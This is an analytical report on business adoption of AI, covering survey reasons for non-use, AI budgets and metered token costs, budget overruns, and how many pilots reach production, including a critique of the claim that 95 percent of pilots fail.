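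As a description of AI's abilities, "immature" was right for some uses and wrong for others. In October 2025, just before the survey, the best agent could complete only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, so a finance chief had good reason not to hand whole projects to an agent. But AI was already good enough to help draft a letter. The best score has since reached 41 percent, so executives who meant that the technology wasn't good enough should be giving this reason less often. Those who meant that nobody had proved its value may not have changed their minds. Asking the same panel the same question again would show whether their answers have changed.

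Among non-users, only 7 percent of the executives and 3 percent of the Census firms said they don't use AI because they tried it and were disappointed. For most non-users, then, the value of AI is untested rather than disproved. These figures leave out firms that were disappointed by AI but kept paying for it, because those firms still count as users.

Between 42 and 82 percent of non-users in the CFO Survey, and between about 22 and 38 percent in the Census, gave reasons that could reflect unproven value. They called AI immature, did not know what it could do or found that it had fallen short. The figures are ranges because firms could tick several reasons, so the total depends on how much the answers overlap. These counts are generous, since "lack of knowledge" often means only that the owner hasn't looked. Unproven value could therefore be the main obstacle for mid-sized firms that have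 yet to spend on AI. Among the small firms that dominate the Census, it could be the main obstacle only if many of those that answered "not applicable" meant that they had seen no proof.

An experiment could test what firms mean when they say AI does not apply to them. Researchers could randomly assign a few thousand such firms to four groups. The first would see what AI does in similar businesses, the second would see the same demonstration along with measured returns from those businesses, the third would get free access and training, and a control group would get nothing. If the demonstration alone led firms to take up AI, they had not known what it could do. If firms took it up only when they also saw the returns, they had lacked proof of its value. If firms with free access and training soon stopped using it, they were probably right that AI did not apply to them.

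The euro-area survey included a simpler trial, in which researchers told firms about AI investment by their domestic competitors. Ferrando and colleagues report that these firms raised their own planned AI investment rates by nearly two percentage points. The news might have persuaded firms that AI is useful or just made them afraid of falling behind, so the trial cannot show which kind of ignorance was holding them back.

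The Census Bureau surveys each firm repeatedly, so it could also check how many of the firms that answered "not applicable" later began using AI. Firms have predicted their own use of AI well, but according to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using it did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. The reasons given by firms that have never tried AI deserve at least as much caution.

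### Skills, privacy and regulation

Euro-area firms most often named a lack of AI skills as an obstacle (25 percent), followed by concerns about data, privacy and ethics and incompatibility with existing systems (19 percent each). Sixteen percent said AI was not useful to them, and 13 percent distrusted its results. The least common answer, at 9 percent, was that AI would cost more than it was worth, which is the closest any of these surveys comes to a question about the return on AI.

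Ferrando and colleagues conclude that AI's irrelevance and poor economics hold firms back less than problems such as a lack of skills and incompatible systems. Their own figures make this doubtful for firms that use no AI. The question went to all firms except the 7 percent that use AI significantly, so most of those who answered already use it to some extent and are unlikely to call it useless. Non-users are 30 percent of all firms. If all the "not useful" answers came from them, about half of them gave that reason. The true share is probably somewhat lower, but it must be well above the 16 percent among all firms that answered.

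The same problem affects the comparison by age. Among firms less than five years old, 23 percent said AI was not useful and 21 percent distrusted its results, more than in any other age group. But young firms are also more likely to use AI intensively, and intensive users were not asked the question, so the young firms that remained were perhaps unusually sceptical. That could explain the high percentages, which otherwise seem strange for firms founded around the time ChatGPT came out.

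A lack of skills is a plausible alternative to unproven value as an explanation, but the complaint is ambiguous. A firm that has never bought AI will have workers who have never trained on it, so "our workers are untrained" may describe the lack of AI rather than explain it. An owner who was sure of a large return would also probably pay for training, so a complaint about skills may reflect doubt about value. The most convincing evidence that skills hold firms back comes from companies with venture capital. Among them, 39 percent named skills and 31 percent incompatible systems, but only 1 percent distrusted AI's results. These firms seem to want more AI but lack the people and systems for it. There are probably few of them in the sample, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Among family-owned or single-owner firms, 18 percent said AI was not useful, compared with 12 percent of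 listed companies.

A British government survey, *AI Adoption Research*, also found that firms most often mention limited skills and no identified need for AI. Only a third of the firms planning to use AI felt ready to do so.

Privacy is a clearer alternative explanation than unproven business value would allow for, because evidence of profit would not remove the concern. A law firm worried about sending client files to an outside supplier would still worry if its competitors had doubled their earnings. In the euro area, 23 percent of large firms named data, privacy or ethical concerns, compared with 16 percent of small and medium-sized ones. The share was highest in information technology and research, at 26 percent, and 23 percent of firms in that group also distrusted AI's results. Firms in that group are among the heaviest users of AI, so their doubts probably come from experience.

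Surveys of obstacles cannot show how much AI use would rise if an obstacle went away. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from Britain's Productivity Institute, try to get closer to an answer by comparing 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They find less AI use where more firms report "mismatch", meaning a lack of data or expertise, incompatible systems, or no use for AI. This association has strengthened over time. The associations with cost and with legal, ethical and privacy concerns have weakened, which suggests that privacy may be becoming less of an obstacle. Because the mismatch index combines "no use for AI" with "no expertise", it cannot separate the two explanations that are most important to distinguish.

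The method controls for lasting differences between countries and between industries, and for changes that affect everyone in the same year, so a country's good schools, for example, could not produce the result by themselves. But the complaints and the AI use come from the same year, and Cette and colleagues warn that the causation may be reversed, because firms that use more AI may run into more skill shortages. The OECD overview gives an example from Canada, where the industries that led in AI between 2017 and 2019 reported much greater shortages of computing and data skills than other industries, presumably not because a shortage of data scientists encourages firms to adopt AI.

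Cette and colleagues have firmer evidence on training and management, because they measured these before the period they studied. Industries that had invested more in computer training and in how they organised their work later used more AI. The AI use can't have caused the earlier training, but good managers might have caused both.

Only 4 percent of the American executives and 3 percent of the Census firms said that laws prevented or restricted their use of AI. Yet Cette and colleagues find less AI use where governments regulate digital markets heavily, protect suppliers of energy, communications and business services from competition, or make it hard to dismiss workers. They test whether a national rule is associated with lower AI use especially in the industries most exposed to it. Strict dismissal rules, for example, should matter most where workers change jobs often. This is better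 evidence than a simple comparison of countries, since a general national dislike of AI would lower use in every industry. The exposed industries could still differ in some other way that explains the result.

The two findings are compatible because most of these rules are not about AI. A hotel owner who avoids reorganising her staff because dismissals are expensive may never connect this with the booking software she didn't buy, so she might well tick "not applicable" on a list of reasons for not using AI.

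## How firms budget for AI and what it costs to run

In the surveys of non-users, few firms gave price as a reason for not using AI. Firms that use AI worry much more about cost, and many have spent more on it than they planned. Large firms now seem to pay for most of their AI from ordinary budgets, which counts against the idea that this spending is experimental.

### Where the money comes from

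A firm can pay for AI from an innovation fund, the budget of the department that uses it, the central IT budget, or a separate AI budget line. Innovation funds most closely match the experimental money in the claim, because managers set them up to try things out and can close them without disrupting much regular work.

Much of the evidence on how firms budget for AI comes from investors. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, surveyed 100 chief information officers, the executives who run a company's technology. Innovation budgets covered only 7 percent of spending on large language models by spring 2025, down from a quarter a year earlier, as central IT and business units paid a larger share. Total spending was growing fast, so the amount of innovation money may not have fallen, but total spending would have had to reach about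 3.6 times its earlier level to keep that amount the same. If a firm's spending only doubled from $100,000 to $200,000, for example, its innovation money would have fallen from $25,000 to $14,000.

Wang and colleagues published their survey for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, warns that Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, and that Menlo Ventures, which publishes another widely cited survey, has invested in Anthropic. Both firms gain if people believe that AI budgets are permanent, as does Madrona, which backs AI start-ups. Madrona's *Harnessing Enterprise Value* reports that nearly half of 150 senior buyers have a separate AI budget line with new money in it.

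Consultancies that sell advice on AI describe the same shift. Michael Chui of McKinsey, commenting on the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, says that firms increasingly treat chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, like office software. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries, and 79 percent said that AI would remain a top investment priority even in a recession. Their priorities could change in an actual recession, but the answer suggests that most of them do not see AI as an experiment.

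None of these sources is neutral, but the shift is plausible because a firm that has bought 2,000 seats can hardly keep paying for them from a fund meant for trials. Many organisations also tell their technology teams to fund AI out of savings on other technology, according to iStart's *FinOps steps up as AI spend explodes*.

Money for AI can be easy to withdraw even when it comes from a firm's ordinary IT budget. Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026) asked technology executives how long their enterprise contracts last. Historically, 55 percent of contracts ran for 25 to 36 months. Now only 25 percent do, and the largest group, at 48 percent, runs for 13 to 24 months. The question covered enterprise contracts in general, and the historical figures rely on the executives' memories, so the results are weak evidence about AI contracts in particular. But they suggest that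 a firm can move AI into its IT budget without committing to any one product for long, which supports Ball's advice to look at the contract as well as the budget.

These surveys provide almost no information about small firms. A five-person accountancy practice that pays for three chatbot subscriptions with a company card probably has no innovation fund, and it makes little sense to ask whether its spending is experimental. Being able to cancel the subscriptions next month doesn't show that they are an experiment, because the practice can also cancel its accounting software.

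### How much firms spend

The typical firm spends little on AI. In the CFO Survey, the median firm had spent about $2,000 in 2025 and expected to spend $35,000 in 2026. The increase looks large because the 2025 median was close to zero, with about four in ten firms having spent nothing. Baslandze and colleagues found a median for 2026 of $300,000 among firms with at least 500 employees and $12,500 among smaller ones. At $240 a year for a Standard ChatGPT Business seat, those sums would buy 1,250 and 52 seats respectively.

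Firms expect to spend most of their AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training. Among the 183 executives who answered a question about the type of spending, those at large firms expected these to take 55 percent of the budget, and those at small firms expected 64 percent. Large firms expected to put another 31 percent into developing their own systems and 13 percent into hardware. A firm can stop paying for most subscriptions, services and training fairly quickly, whichever budget they come from, but it cannot easily recover what it spent on a system built around its own data.

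Firms in the CFO Survey expected to spend a mean of $8.3 million on AI in 2026, more than 200 times the median, because a few firms spend far more than the rest. KPMG's respondents, all from organisations with revenue above $50 million, planned to spend an average of $188 million over the following 12 months. That average is nearly useless to a finance director who wants to know what similar firms spend.

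Budget shares are also hard to compare. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million and found that business functions, such as marketing or finance, had devoted an average of 12 percent of their budgets to AI in 2025. This seems high next to the CFO Survey, where the median firm has revenue of $46 million and expects to spend less than 0.1 percent of it on AI. Gartner's respondents may have counted ordinary software that now includes AI, or left wages out of their budgets. About 11 percent of them didn't know what their function had spent.

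In McKinsey's survey, 28 percent of respondents said their organisations spend more than a tenth of their technology budget on AI, and 60 percent expected AI investment to rise over the next year. In Gartner's survey, 85 percent of functional leaders planned an increase. Later in the summer, KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026) also described planned investment as rising. These plans are weak evidence of value, since a firm could plan to spend more because AI has paid off, because competitors are spending more or because it expects the same work to cost more.

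Suppliers' revenue can be used to check what buyers say they spend. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $1.7 billion on generative AI in 2023, $11.5 billion in 2024 and $37 billion in 2025. Growth this large would be hard to explain if firms had only told survey researchers that they were spending more. But adding up suppliers' revenue can count the same dollar twice. If a bank pays a software company $100 for a coding assistant, and that company pays $60 of it to Anthropic for the underlying model, the two suppliers report a total of $160 in revenue, although the bank spent only $100.

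Costa points out that Anthropic reports sales through cloud resellers gross, which means it counts the customer's whole payment, including the reseller's share. This correctly measures what customers pay, but it makes Anthropic look larger relative to a supplier that counts only its own share. Revenue can also greatly understate how much AI is used. In August 2025 the American government bought access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency, and to Gemini for $0.47. A supplier's revenue also doesn't show which of its customers' budgets the money came from.

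### How metered pricing works

For each attempt at a task, a firm with metered access pays for the tokens it sends to the model, the tokens the model produces, and any tools the model uses, such as a search service. Suppliers charge more for output than for input, usually two to six times as much.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in early July 2026 as about $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, a lawyer who sends the model a 20,000-token contract and gets back a 1,000-token answer pays about 13 cents, 10 for the contract and 3 for the answer. An older lightweight model, at $0.20 and $1.25 per million tokens, would do the same job, perhaps less well, for about half a cent.

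An agent turns this one exchange into many, and its software often resends the whole history at each step because the model keeps no memory between calls. If the agent takes ten steps, adding 2,000 tokens to the history and writing 1,000 tokens of output each time, it uses 290,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens in total. The lawyer's question then costs $1.75, more than 13 times the cost of the single exchange, and twice that if the agent gets it wrong and starts again.

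Suppliers give discounts of up to 90 percent on input that the model has recently processed, through what is called prompt caching. If the full discount applied to everything the agent resends, the $1.75 would fall to about 62 cents. Suppliers also typically halve the price for work that can wait, which helps a firm that sorts invoices overnight but not one that answers customers in live chat.

How much more an agent costs depends heavily on what it is compared with. Costa puts an agent's token use at about seven times that of a single prompt, while McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* says that agents can use roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Both figures could be right, since agents' tasks may range from looking up a delivery date to rewriting a program for hours. According to McKinsey, about 60 percent of the cost of an agent's task comes from checking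 and repairing its first answer.

Metered bills are hard to predict because a firm controls what it sends but not how long the answers are. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, tested how much the wording of a request affects the length of the answer. They took 15,961 real requests, made a more or less polite version of each, and sent both the original and the new version to GPT-4-Turbo. Politeness shortened the answers by about 14 tokens, or 3 percent of an average answer. That is too little to make a firm miss its budget, and the model is now very old.

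Differences between tasks matter far more. The answers in the same experiment averaged about 490 tokens, with a standard deviation of more than 290. The spread is even wider with agents, and McKinsey reports that the cost of a single programming task can vary by a factor of 30 between runs. A firm that runs the task a hundred times in a pilot and budgets for the average may still exceed its budget because of a few very long runs. It can reduce this risk by capping the length of answers and the number of retries, though a cap will sometimes stop an agent that was about to succeed.

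### Why bills rise while token prices fall

A firm's metered bill is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens per task and the price per token. The bill rises when total token use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose 100 employees each give a model ten tasks a day, at 5,000 tokens per task and $10 per million tokens, so the firm pays $50 a day. A year later the price has fallen to $4, but 200 employees use the model. Each still gives it ten tasks a day, but agents now do the tasks and use 35,000 tokens on each. The firm pays $280 a day, more than five times as much, although the price per token fell by 60 percent.

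The reported collapse in prices also applies to models that many firms no longer want. McKinsey cites a fall from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens by 2024 for a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Costa finds that prices per token levelled off in 2025 and that prices for the best models have since gone up. A firm that always moves to the newest model may never see the price fall. McKinsey complains that firms often use expensive models for simple work. Some of these firms could presumably cut their bills substantially by switching to cheaper models, without anyone noticing a difference.

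A firm's AI bill can rise just because the supplier changes how it charges. Under a flat fee, the supplier bears the cost of heavy users. GitHub reportedly lost about $20 per user per month in the early days of its coding assistant, which cost $10 a month. Charging those customers the cost of their usage would have tripled their bills. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI moved some services from flat fees to usage-based billing, according to Consultancy.uk's *CEOs stung by surprise costs begin scaling back AI initiatives* (2026).

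Buyers don't much like the shift to usage-based pricing. Madrona found that nearly half of its buyers encounter this model most often, but fewer prefer it. Their favourite was paying by outcome, for example for each customer complaint resolved, which was also the model they encountered least. A year earlier, the chief information officers surveyed by Wang and colleagues mostly wanted to pay for AI applications by usage, because they worried about how to define and measure an outcome. The samples differ, so buyers may not have changed their minds, but if they did, a year of unpredictable bills could well be why.

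A rising AI bill can be worthwhile. If a $280 day of AI work replaces $1,000 of other costs, the firm in the example above benefits from its employees' heavy use. But the bill comes every month, and the benefit may be hard to see in the accounts.

### Budget overruns and cost controls

Most large firms spend more on AI than they planned. In February 2026 the research agency Sapio surveyed 500 finance leaders at American and British organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Hubley (2026), in *The AI Spending Data Your Board Is About to Ask You About*, reports that 79 percent had gone over budget on AI in the past 12 months. Hubley wrote for DoiT, which commissioned the survey and sells tools for controlling AI costs. McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence* puts the share at 93 percent. McKinsey also sells help with these costs, and its figure counts a firm that went over by 2 percent the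 same as one that spent double its budget.

Overruns were most common at the firms that rated their own cost management most highly. Of these, 89 percent went over budget, by an average of 31 percent. Of the firms that had only begun to manage such costs, 69 percent went over, by an average of 16 percent. Hubley thinks the better-managed firms run larger programmes and notice overruns that others miss. This is plausible, but the ratings are doubtful. Ninety-three percent of top executives called their organisation's cost management mature, compared with 60 percent of managers. Hubley treats both groups as describing the same organisations, although a survey of 500 individuals probably reached mostly different ones. The difference between mature and immature firms may therefore partly reflect whether an executive or a manager answered the survey.

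Uber's chief technology officer said in May 2026 that the company had used up its AI budget for the whole year by April, after giving agentic coding tools to roughly 5,000 engineers. The heaviest users were each spending between $500 and $2,000 a month. Uber responded by capping spending at $1,500 per employee per month. The cap restrains only the very heaviest users and would still allow those 5,000 engineers to spend a total of $90 million a year.

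Uber's reaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that its AI budget was experimental. A firm can let a trial end when the money runs out, but Uber found more money and set a limit. The surveys also suggest that firms are spending on more than experiments, since most large firms have gone over budget and most plan to spend more. Going over budget shows that a firm forecast badly, but it doesn't show that the firm regrets the purchase.

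Many firms can't see everything they spend on AI. In McKinsey's experience, 20 to 30 percent of AI spending is often unaccounted for, because departments buy tools separately and employees build agents without telling the IT department. Costa describes a company that discovered $120,000 a year of AI purchases on employees' cards, none of which appeared on any supplier's dashboard. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 35 percent of organisations had full visibility of their AI operating costs, and UC Today reports that another 42 percent in that survey had partial visibility. Of the American organisations that KPMG (2026) surveyed, 66 percent had monitoring dashboards but only 26 percent could see their full costs in real time.

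Firms are catching up on managing AI costs. CIO Dive reports that nearly all of the 1,192 respondents to an annual survey of technology cost managers now work on AI spending, up from 63 percent in 2025. Among organisations surveyed by KPMG, 54 percent require a cost review before approving an AI project, and 40 percent set budgets for usage or tokens. Some firms charge each department for the tokens it uses, while others automatically send simple requests to cheaper models. McKinsey mentions companies that have removed leaderboards on which employees competed to use the most AI. About a third of the organisations in a McKinsey survey say they have saved 20 to 30 percent through measures like these.

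KPMG also found that 15 percent of organisations with full visibility of their costs report an established return on AI, compared with 3 percent of those without it. Tracking costs may have contributed very little to this difference, because a firm that has run AI in production for two years has had time both to build a cost dashboard and to earn a return.

### Cost per successful task

A successful result can cost much more than a single attempt. Costa recommends dividing the cost of one attempt by the success rate, which gives a measure that earlier researchers called cost-of-pass. If a model succeeds a quarter of the time, the firm pays for four attempts on average to get each success.

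The table compares two hypothetical models. The last row assumes that an employee spends three minutes checking each attempt, which costs $2 at $40 an hour.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Success rate | 25% | 80% |
| Average attempts per success | 4 | 1.25 |
| Cost per success, model only | $0.80 | $0.63 |
| Cost per success, with $2 of checking per attempt | $8.80 | $3.13 |

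Model A costs less than half as much as model B per attempt but more per success, and nearly three times as much per success once someone has to check the work. Even if model A were free, the firm would still pay $8 in checking for each success, so lower token prices can't make up for a model that fails most of the time when people have to find the failures.

The calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, which is often too optimistic. A model that has misread a badly scanned invoice twice will probably misread it a third time.

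Human checking can cost more than the model. McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 percent of the variable cost of a customer service agent in banking, and tokens only 20 to 25 percent. Token costs are much more significant for writing code. Banks save money by checking only some of the work, and McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 percent of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. Reviewing so few makes sense for an agent that rarely fails, but with model A it would let most of the failures through to customers.

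The model that solves the most tasks may not be the best value. Costa cites tests on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 61.8 percent of the tasks at $3.54 per success, and GPT-4.1 solved 53.3 percent at $0.98 per success. Both models are long out of date, but a firm could easily face the same choice today. Costs also rose with difficulty. A success on the hardest tasks cost more than six times as much as one on the easiest with Claude, and more than seven times as much with OpenAI's o1. A pilot that uses only simple cases will therefore make production look much cheaper than it would be.

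The cost per customer falls as volume rises, because some costs are fixed. In one of McKinsey's examples, an agent that helps a bank take on 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, or $4 to $6 per customer. At 5,000 customers it costs $15,000 to $20,000, or $3 to $4 each. A small pilot can make an agent look too expensive for this reason alone, especially if the firm includes the cost of the staff who maintain it.

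### When cost limits use

One in five McKinsey respondents at organisations that use AI said operating costs, including tokens, had limited their use of it. The share hardly varied with company size. It was highest in technology (25 percent) and finance (24 percent), and lowest in the public sector and in consumer goods and retail (12 percent each). The samples for single industries are small, but the pattern makes sense because firms that use more AI have larger bills.

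A much higher share of organisations in KPMG's survey, 49%, had delayed or scaled back agents when the costs began to outweigh the benefits. But the two surveys asked about different things, so a firm that postponed one agent in one department could say yes to KPMG and still truthfully tell McKinsey that cost had not limited its use of AI. KPMG's wording also includes the benefits, so some of these firms may have had an agent that was affordable but not very useful.

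Complaints about cost, like complaints about skills, may reflect doubt about value, since a firm that is sure an agent saves $10 for every $3 spent should be willing to fund it. Tinkoff and colleagues classify 6 percent of respondents as high performers, meaning that they attribute at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and describe its value as significant. These respondents are the least likely to doubt AI's value, yet 18 percent of them said that cost had limited their use of coding agents, compared with 6 percent of other respondents. There are only 92 high performers and they judged their own success, but unproven value is unlikely to explain why they limited their use. They may have reached the point where spending another $1,000 on tokens would return less than $1,000.

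Running costs have therefore become a separate limit on AI use for some firms, most clearly for those that get the most out of coding agents. About one in ten respondents said that cost had limited their organisation's use of chatbots, roughly the same share as for agents and for coding agents. But more organisations use chatbots widely, so cost probably limits a smaller proportion of those that use them.

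## How pilots are run and how many reach production

Most AI pilots at large firms do not reach production. In Madrona's May 2026 survey of senior buyers at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, 83 percent said their firms had turned fewer than half of their pilots into full deployments in the past year. This supports the claim that unproven value limits adoption only if doubts about value ended the pilots. A firm may also stop a pilot because it wasn't ready for the system or because the product was bad.

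### The stages of a pilot

In a careful pilot, a firm chooses a task, measures how well people do it now (the baseline), and tests the AI on the firm's own data. Its lawyers and security staff review the system, its IT staff connect it to other software, and someone decides whether to extend or stop the trial.

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) describes how a large American logistics company automated its invoice processing. The company runs a fleet of refrigerated trailers, and repair shops across the country send it more than 100,000 invoices a year, some by fax or phone. Seven employees worked full-time on matching, checking and entering them. The task was promising for AI because the volume was high and an employee could tell whether the result was right.

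Other firms choose tasks for AI less well. Gartner found that the two AI uses leaders most often pursued in IT, detecting security threats and automating the service desk, were not among the three that most often brought positive returns. A pilot on a poorly chosen task may continue until somebody asks what the firm has gained. The firm can then easily conclude that AI isn't worth the money in general, when the problem was the choice of task.

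The logistics company could have worked out a baseline from its payroll. If seven people each spend 1,800 hours a year on 100,000 invoices, each invoice takes about seven and a half minutes. The company can then use a pilot to test whether checking the AI's work takes less time than that. But 37 percent of Madrona's respondents work for firms that don't yet measure the value of AI with numbers. A firm that runs a pilot without a baseline will struggle to prove any benefit afterwards, so the AI looks as if it has no value when the problem is that the firm didn't prepare.

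Testing on the firm's own data exposes errors that a vendor's demonstration would not. At the logistics company, experts checked thousands of the system's invoices on top of their normal work and explained each mistake. They would have learned much less from a small test, because a system that gets 100 test invoices right could still have an error rate of 3 percent, or 3,000 wrong invoices a year at a volume of 100,000. When a pilot ends at this stage, the cause is usually the product or the firm's data. In Madrona's survey, 27 percent of respondents put "did not work as promised" among the top three reasons pilots had not led to full contracts, and 20 percent named the state of their own data.

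Thirty-one percent of respondents ranked security, privacy and compliance as the main reason pilots end, far more than chose any other reason, and 52 percent put them in the top three. A bank might test a system on invented customer records and only then learn that its rules forbid sending real ones to the supplier. The pilot then ends because the bank asked its lawyers too late or because the supplier can't meet a reasonable requirement, and the bank still doesn't know what the system would have been worth.

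Pereira and colleagues found that legal, HR, risk and compliance departments were the most frequent source of resistance, at 35 percent, ahead of the employees who would use the system, at 23 percent. They also report that security did not stop any project they studied, but their sample of 51 successful deployments was unlikely to include any project that security had stopped. A survey of more than 600 people reported by Carrier Management (2026) is better evidence that projects can survive strict review. Banks, insurers and other financial firms led every other sector both in how well they governed AI and in how fast they got it into production. But financial firms have had decades of practice with regulators, which firms in less regulated industries, such as furniture making, lack.

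Integration, or connecting the AI to the software where the work is done, was the most common reason in Madrona's top three, at 55 percent. In a pilot, an employee can copy an invoice into a chatbot and paste the answer into the accounts, but this is impractical for 100,000 invoices. The logistics company also had to clear out hundreds of redundant invoice templates before the AI could be useful. Such obstacles are hard to separate from value, because if a system would save $50,000 a year and cost $400,000 to connect, one manager might blame complex integration and another a low return.

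Madrona believes that when firms decide whether to extend a pilot, the formal calculation of return mostly confirms what people already think. Its respondents put user adoption (65 percent), an executive sponsor (61 percent) and smooth integration (59 percent) in their top three deciding factors more often than a clear return (49 percent). However, 29 percent ranked a clear return first, the same share as user adoption, so proof of value does seem to decide the matter for a large minority of firms.

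Unproven value is a less common reason for stopping pilots. Seventeen percent of respondents ranked scrutiny of the return first and 9 percent ranked price first, which together is still less than the share that ranked security first. Some of the 17 percent probably never measured a baseline, so their pilots may have been valuable without anyone being able to show it.

The logistics company's president asked about progress every week, and two junior IT employees worked on the project from the start so that the company could run the system itself. The system now reads invoices however they arrive and enters the data into the company's financial system. To qualify for the study, it had to be in regular use for at least three months and have a measured benefit. The executive Pereira and colleagues quote on the project works for a technology services company, presumably the supplier, and so had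 good reason to describe it favourably.

### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

The best-known figure on AI pilots is much worse than Madrona's. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. They produced it with Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work together. The figure spread after Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, a Fortune article, that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

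The research ran from January to June 2025. The team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who criticised the report in detail, says the Fortune article described a larger sample of 150 interviews and 350 employees.

The 95 percent seems to come from a chart that separates general chatbots from AI tools made for a particular task. Sixty percent of organisations had investigated a task-specific tool, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had successfully implemented one. The figures for chatbots were 80, 50 and 40 percent. Most of the 95 percent had never piloted a task-specific tool. Wiblin points out that 5 out of the 20 percent that did pilot one succeeded, a success rate of a quarter. Challapally and colleagues calculate the share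 of chatbot pilots that succeeded, about 83 percent, but they don't do the same for task-specific tools.

They also use the 5 percent figure for three different things in the summary alone: the share of organisations getting any return, the share of pilots "extracting millions in value" and the share of organisations that reached production. A firm whose tool saves $50,000 a year has reached production and has a return, but it isn't extracting millions.

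The MIT NANDA study also defines success in two different ways. In a note to the chart, a task-specific tool counts as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and return is measured six months after the pilot. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich (2025) quotes the Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, who objects that a project can miss the chart's standard without having zero return. He could find no further support for the 95 percent figure and wants NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

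Wiblin overstates in the other direction by saying that a quarter of custom AI applications rapidly turned a profit. A tool could count as a success if it made staff more productive, even if it had no effect on profit. The sample is also too small to support his figure. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations in the interviews, about ten had piloted a task-specific tool and two or three had succeeded. With three successes among ten firms, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is 7 to 65 percent.

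Six months is a short time to judge such projects, as the Marketing AI Institute also argues. Challapally and colleagues found that large firms took nine months or longer to move from pilot to full implementation, so a project progressing normally at one of them could count as a failure. They acknowledge that the six-month period may understate success.

Another finding in the report is hard to reconcile with the headline figure. Tools developed with outside partners reportedly reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and tools built inside the firm about 33 percent of the time. If so, the overall rate must lie between 33 and 67 percent, above both 5 and 25 percent. But a table in the same report presents almost the same numbers as shares of all successful deployments, which are not success rates. The interviewers asked each firm how many pilots it had launched since January 2024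 and how many were now running at scale, and publishing those answers would settle much of the argument.

The team also had a stake in the conclusion. The report attributes failed pilots to AI that doesn't learn or remember, and recommends agents and the kind of infrastructure that NANDA develops. Wiblin notes that all four authors work on such technology. The newsletter writer msukhareva is less critical of the method, calling it sound but with significant limitations, but also thinks the report is framed to support NANDA's agenda.

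The study gives some evidence that firms had far more trouble with custom tools than with chatbots in early 2025. A corporate lawyer told the researchers that her organisation had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because its answers were better. The study cannot show that 95 percent of pilots bring no return, and the models it describes are now very old.

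### Newer counts of conversion and scaling

Later surveys have larger or better described samples, but they count different things.

| Source | What the figure counts | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | Organisations that successfully implemented a task-specific tool, out of all organisations | 5 |
| Challapally and colleagues | The same, out of organisations that piloted one | 25 |
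| Madrona | Firms that converted fewer than half of their pilots in the past 12 months | 83 |
| Gartner | Organisations that have scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach | 22 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents at organisations using AI who say it is scaling across the enterprise | 44 |

Suppose an insurer gave every employee a chatbot last year and also piloted ten other systems. Three of those reached production, all in the claims department. The insurer belongs to Madrona's 83 percent. Because of the chatbot, a manager there could reasonably tell McKinsey that AI is scaling across the enterprise. Whether the insurer belongs to Gartner's 22 percent depends on which the respondent has in mind, the chatbot or the claims systems.

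Neither Gartner's figure nor McKinsey's measures the share of pilots that reach production. A firm that ran twenty pilots and scaled one across the business would count as a success in both surveys, but a firm that put nine out of ten small pilots into production in a single department might not count as a success in either.

TechInformed warns against comparing the 22 and 44 percent directly, because the surveys use different populations and definitions of scaling. The definitions probably matter more, since a firm can be scaling AI for years before it has "successfully scaled" it. The difference in populations ought to make McKinsey's figure the lower of the two, because its respondents include organisations with less than $50 million in revenue, which Gartner left out and which scale AI less often.

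Respondents also use the word "scaling" loosely. Among those whose organisations use AI, 44 percent said they were scaling it, which is about 39 percent of all respondents. Yet Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47 percent of all respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise. Chatbots are AI, so some respondents must have answered inconsistently.

McKinsey's survey is still useful for judging change because similar samples answered the same question in both years. Among AI-using organisations, the share only experimenting fell from 32 to 22 percent, while the share running pilots rose from 30 to 34 percent and the share scaling AI rose from 38 to 44 percent. With more than 1,500 respondents each year, chance is unlikely to explain the six-point rise in scaling.

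Although 83 percent of Madrona's respondents said their firms converted half or fewer of their pilots to production, the average conversion rate was probably about a third. Thirty-five percent of respondents said their firms converted fewer than a quarter of their pilots, 48 percent said between a quarter and a half, 16 percent said between a half and three quarters, and 1 percent said more. The average would be 21 percent if every firm were at the bottom of its range and 46 percent if every firm were at the top. The true rate may be higher, because a pilot that began in April had little chance of reaching production before the survey in May.

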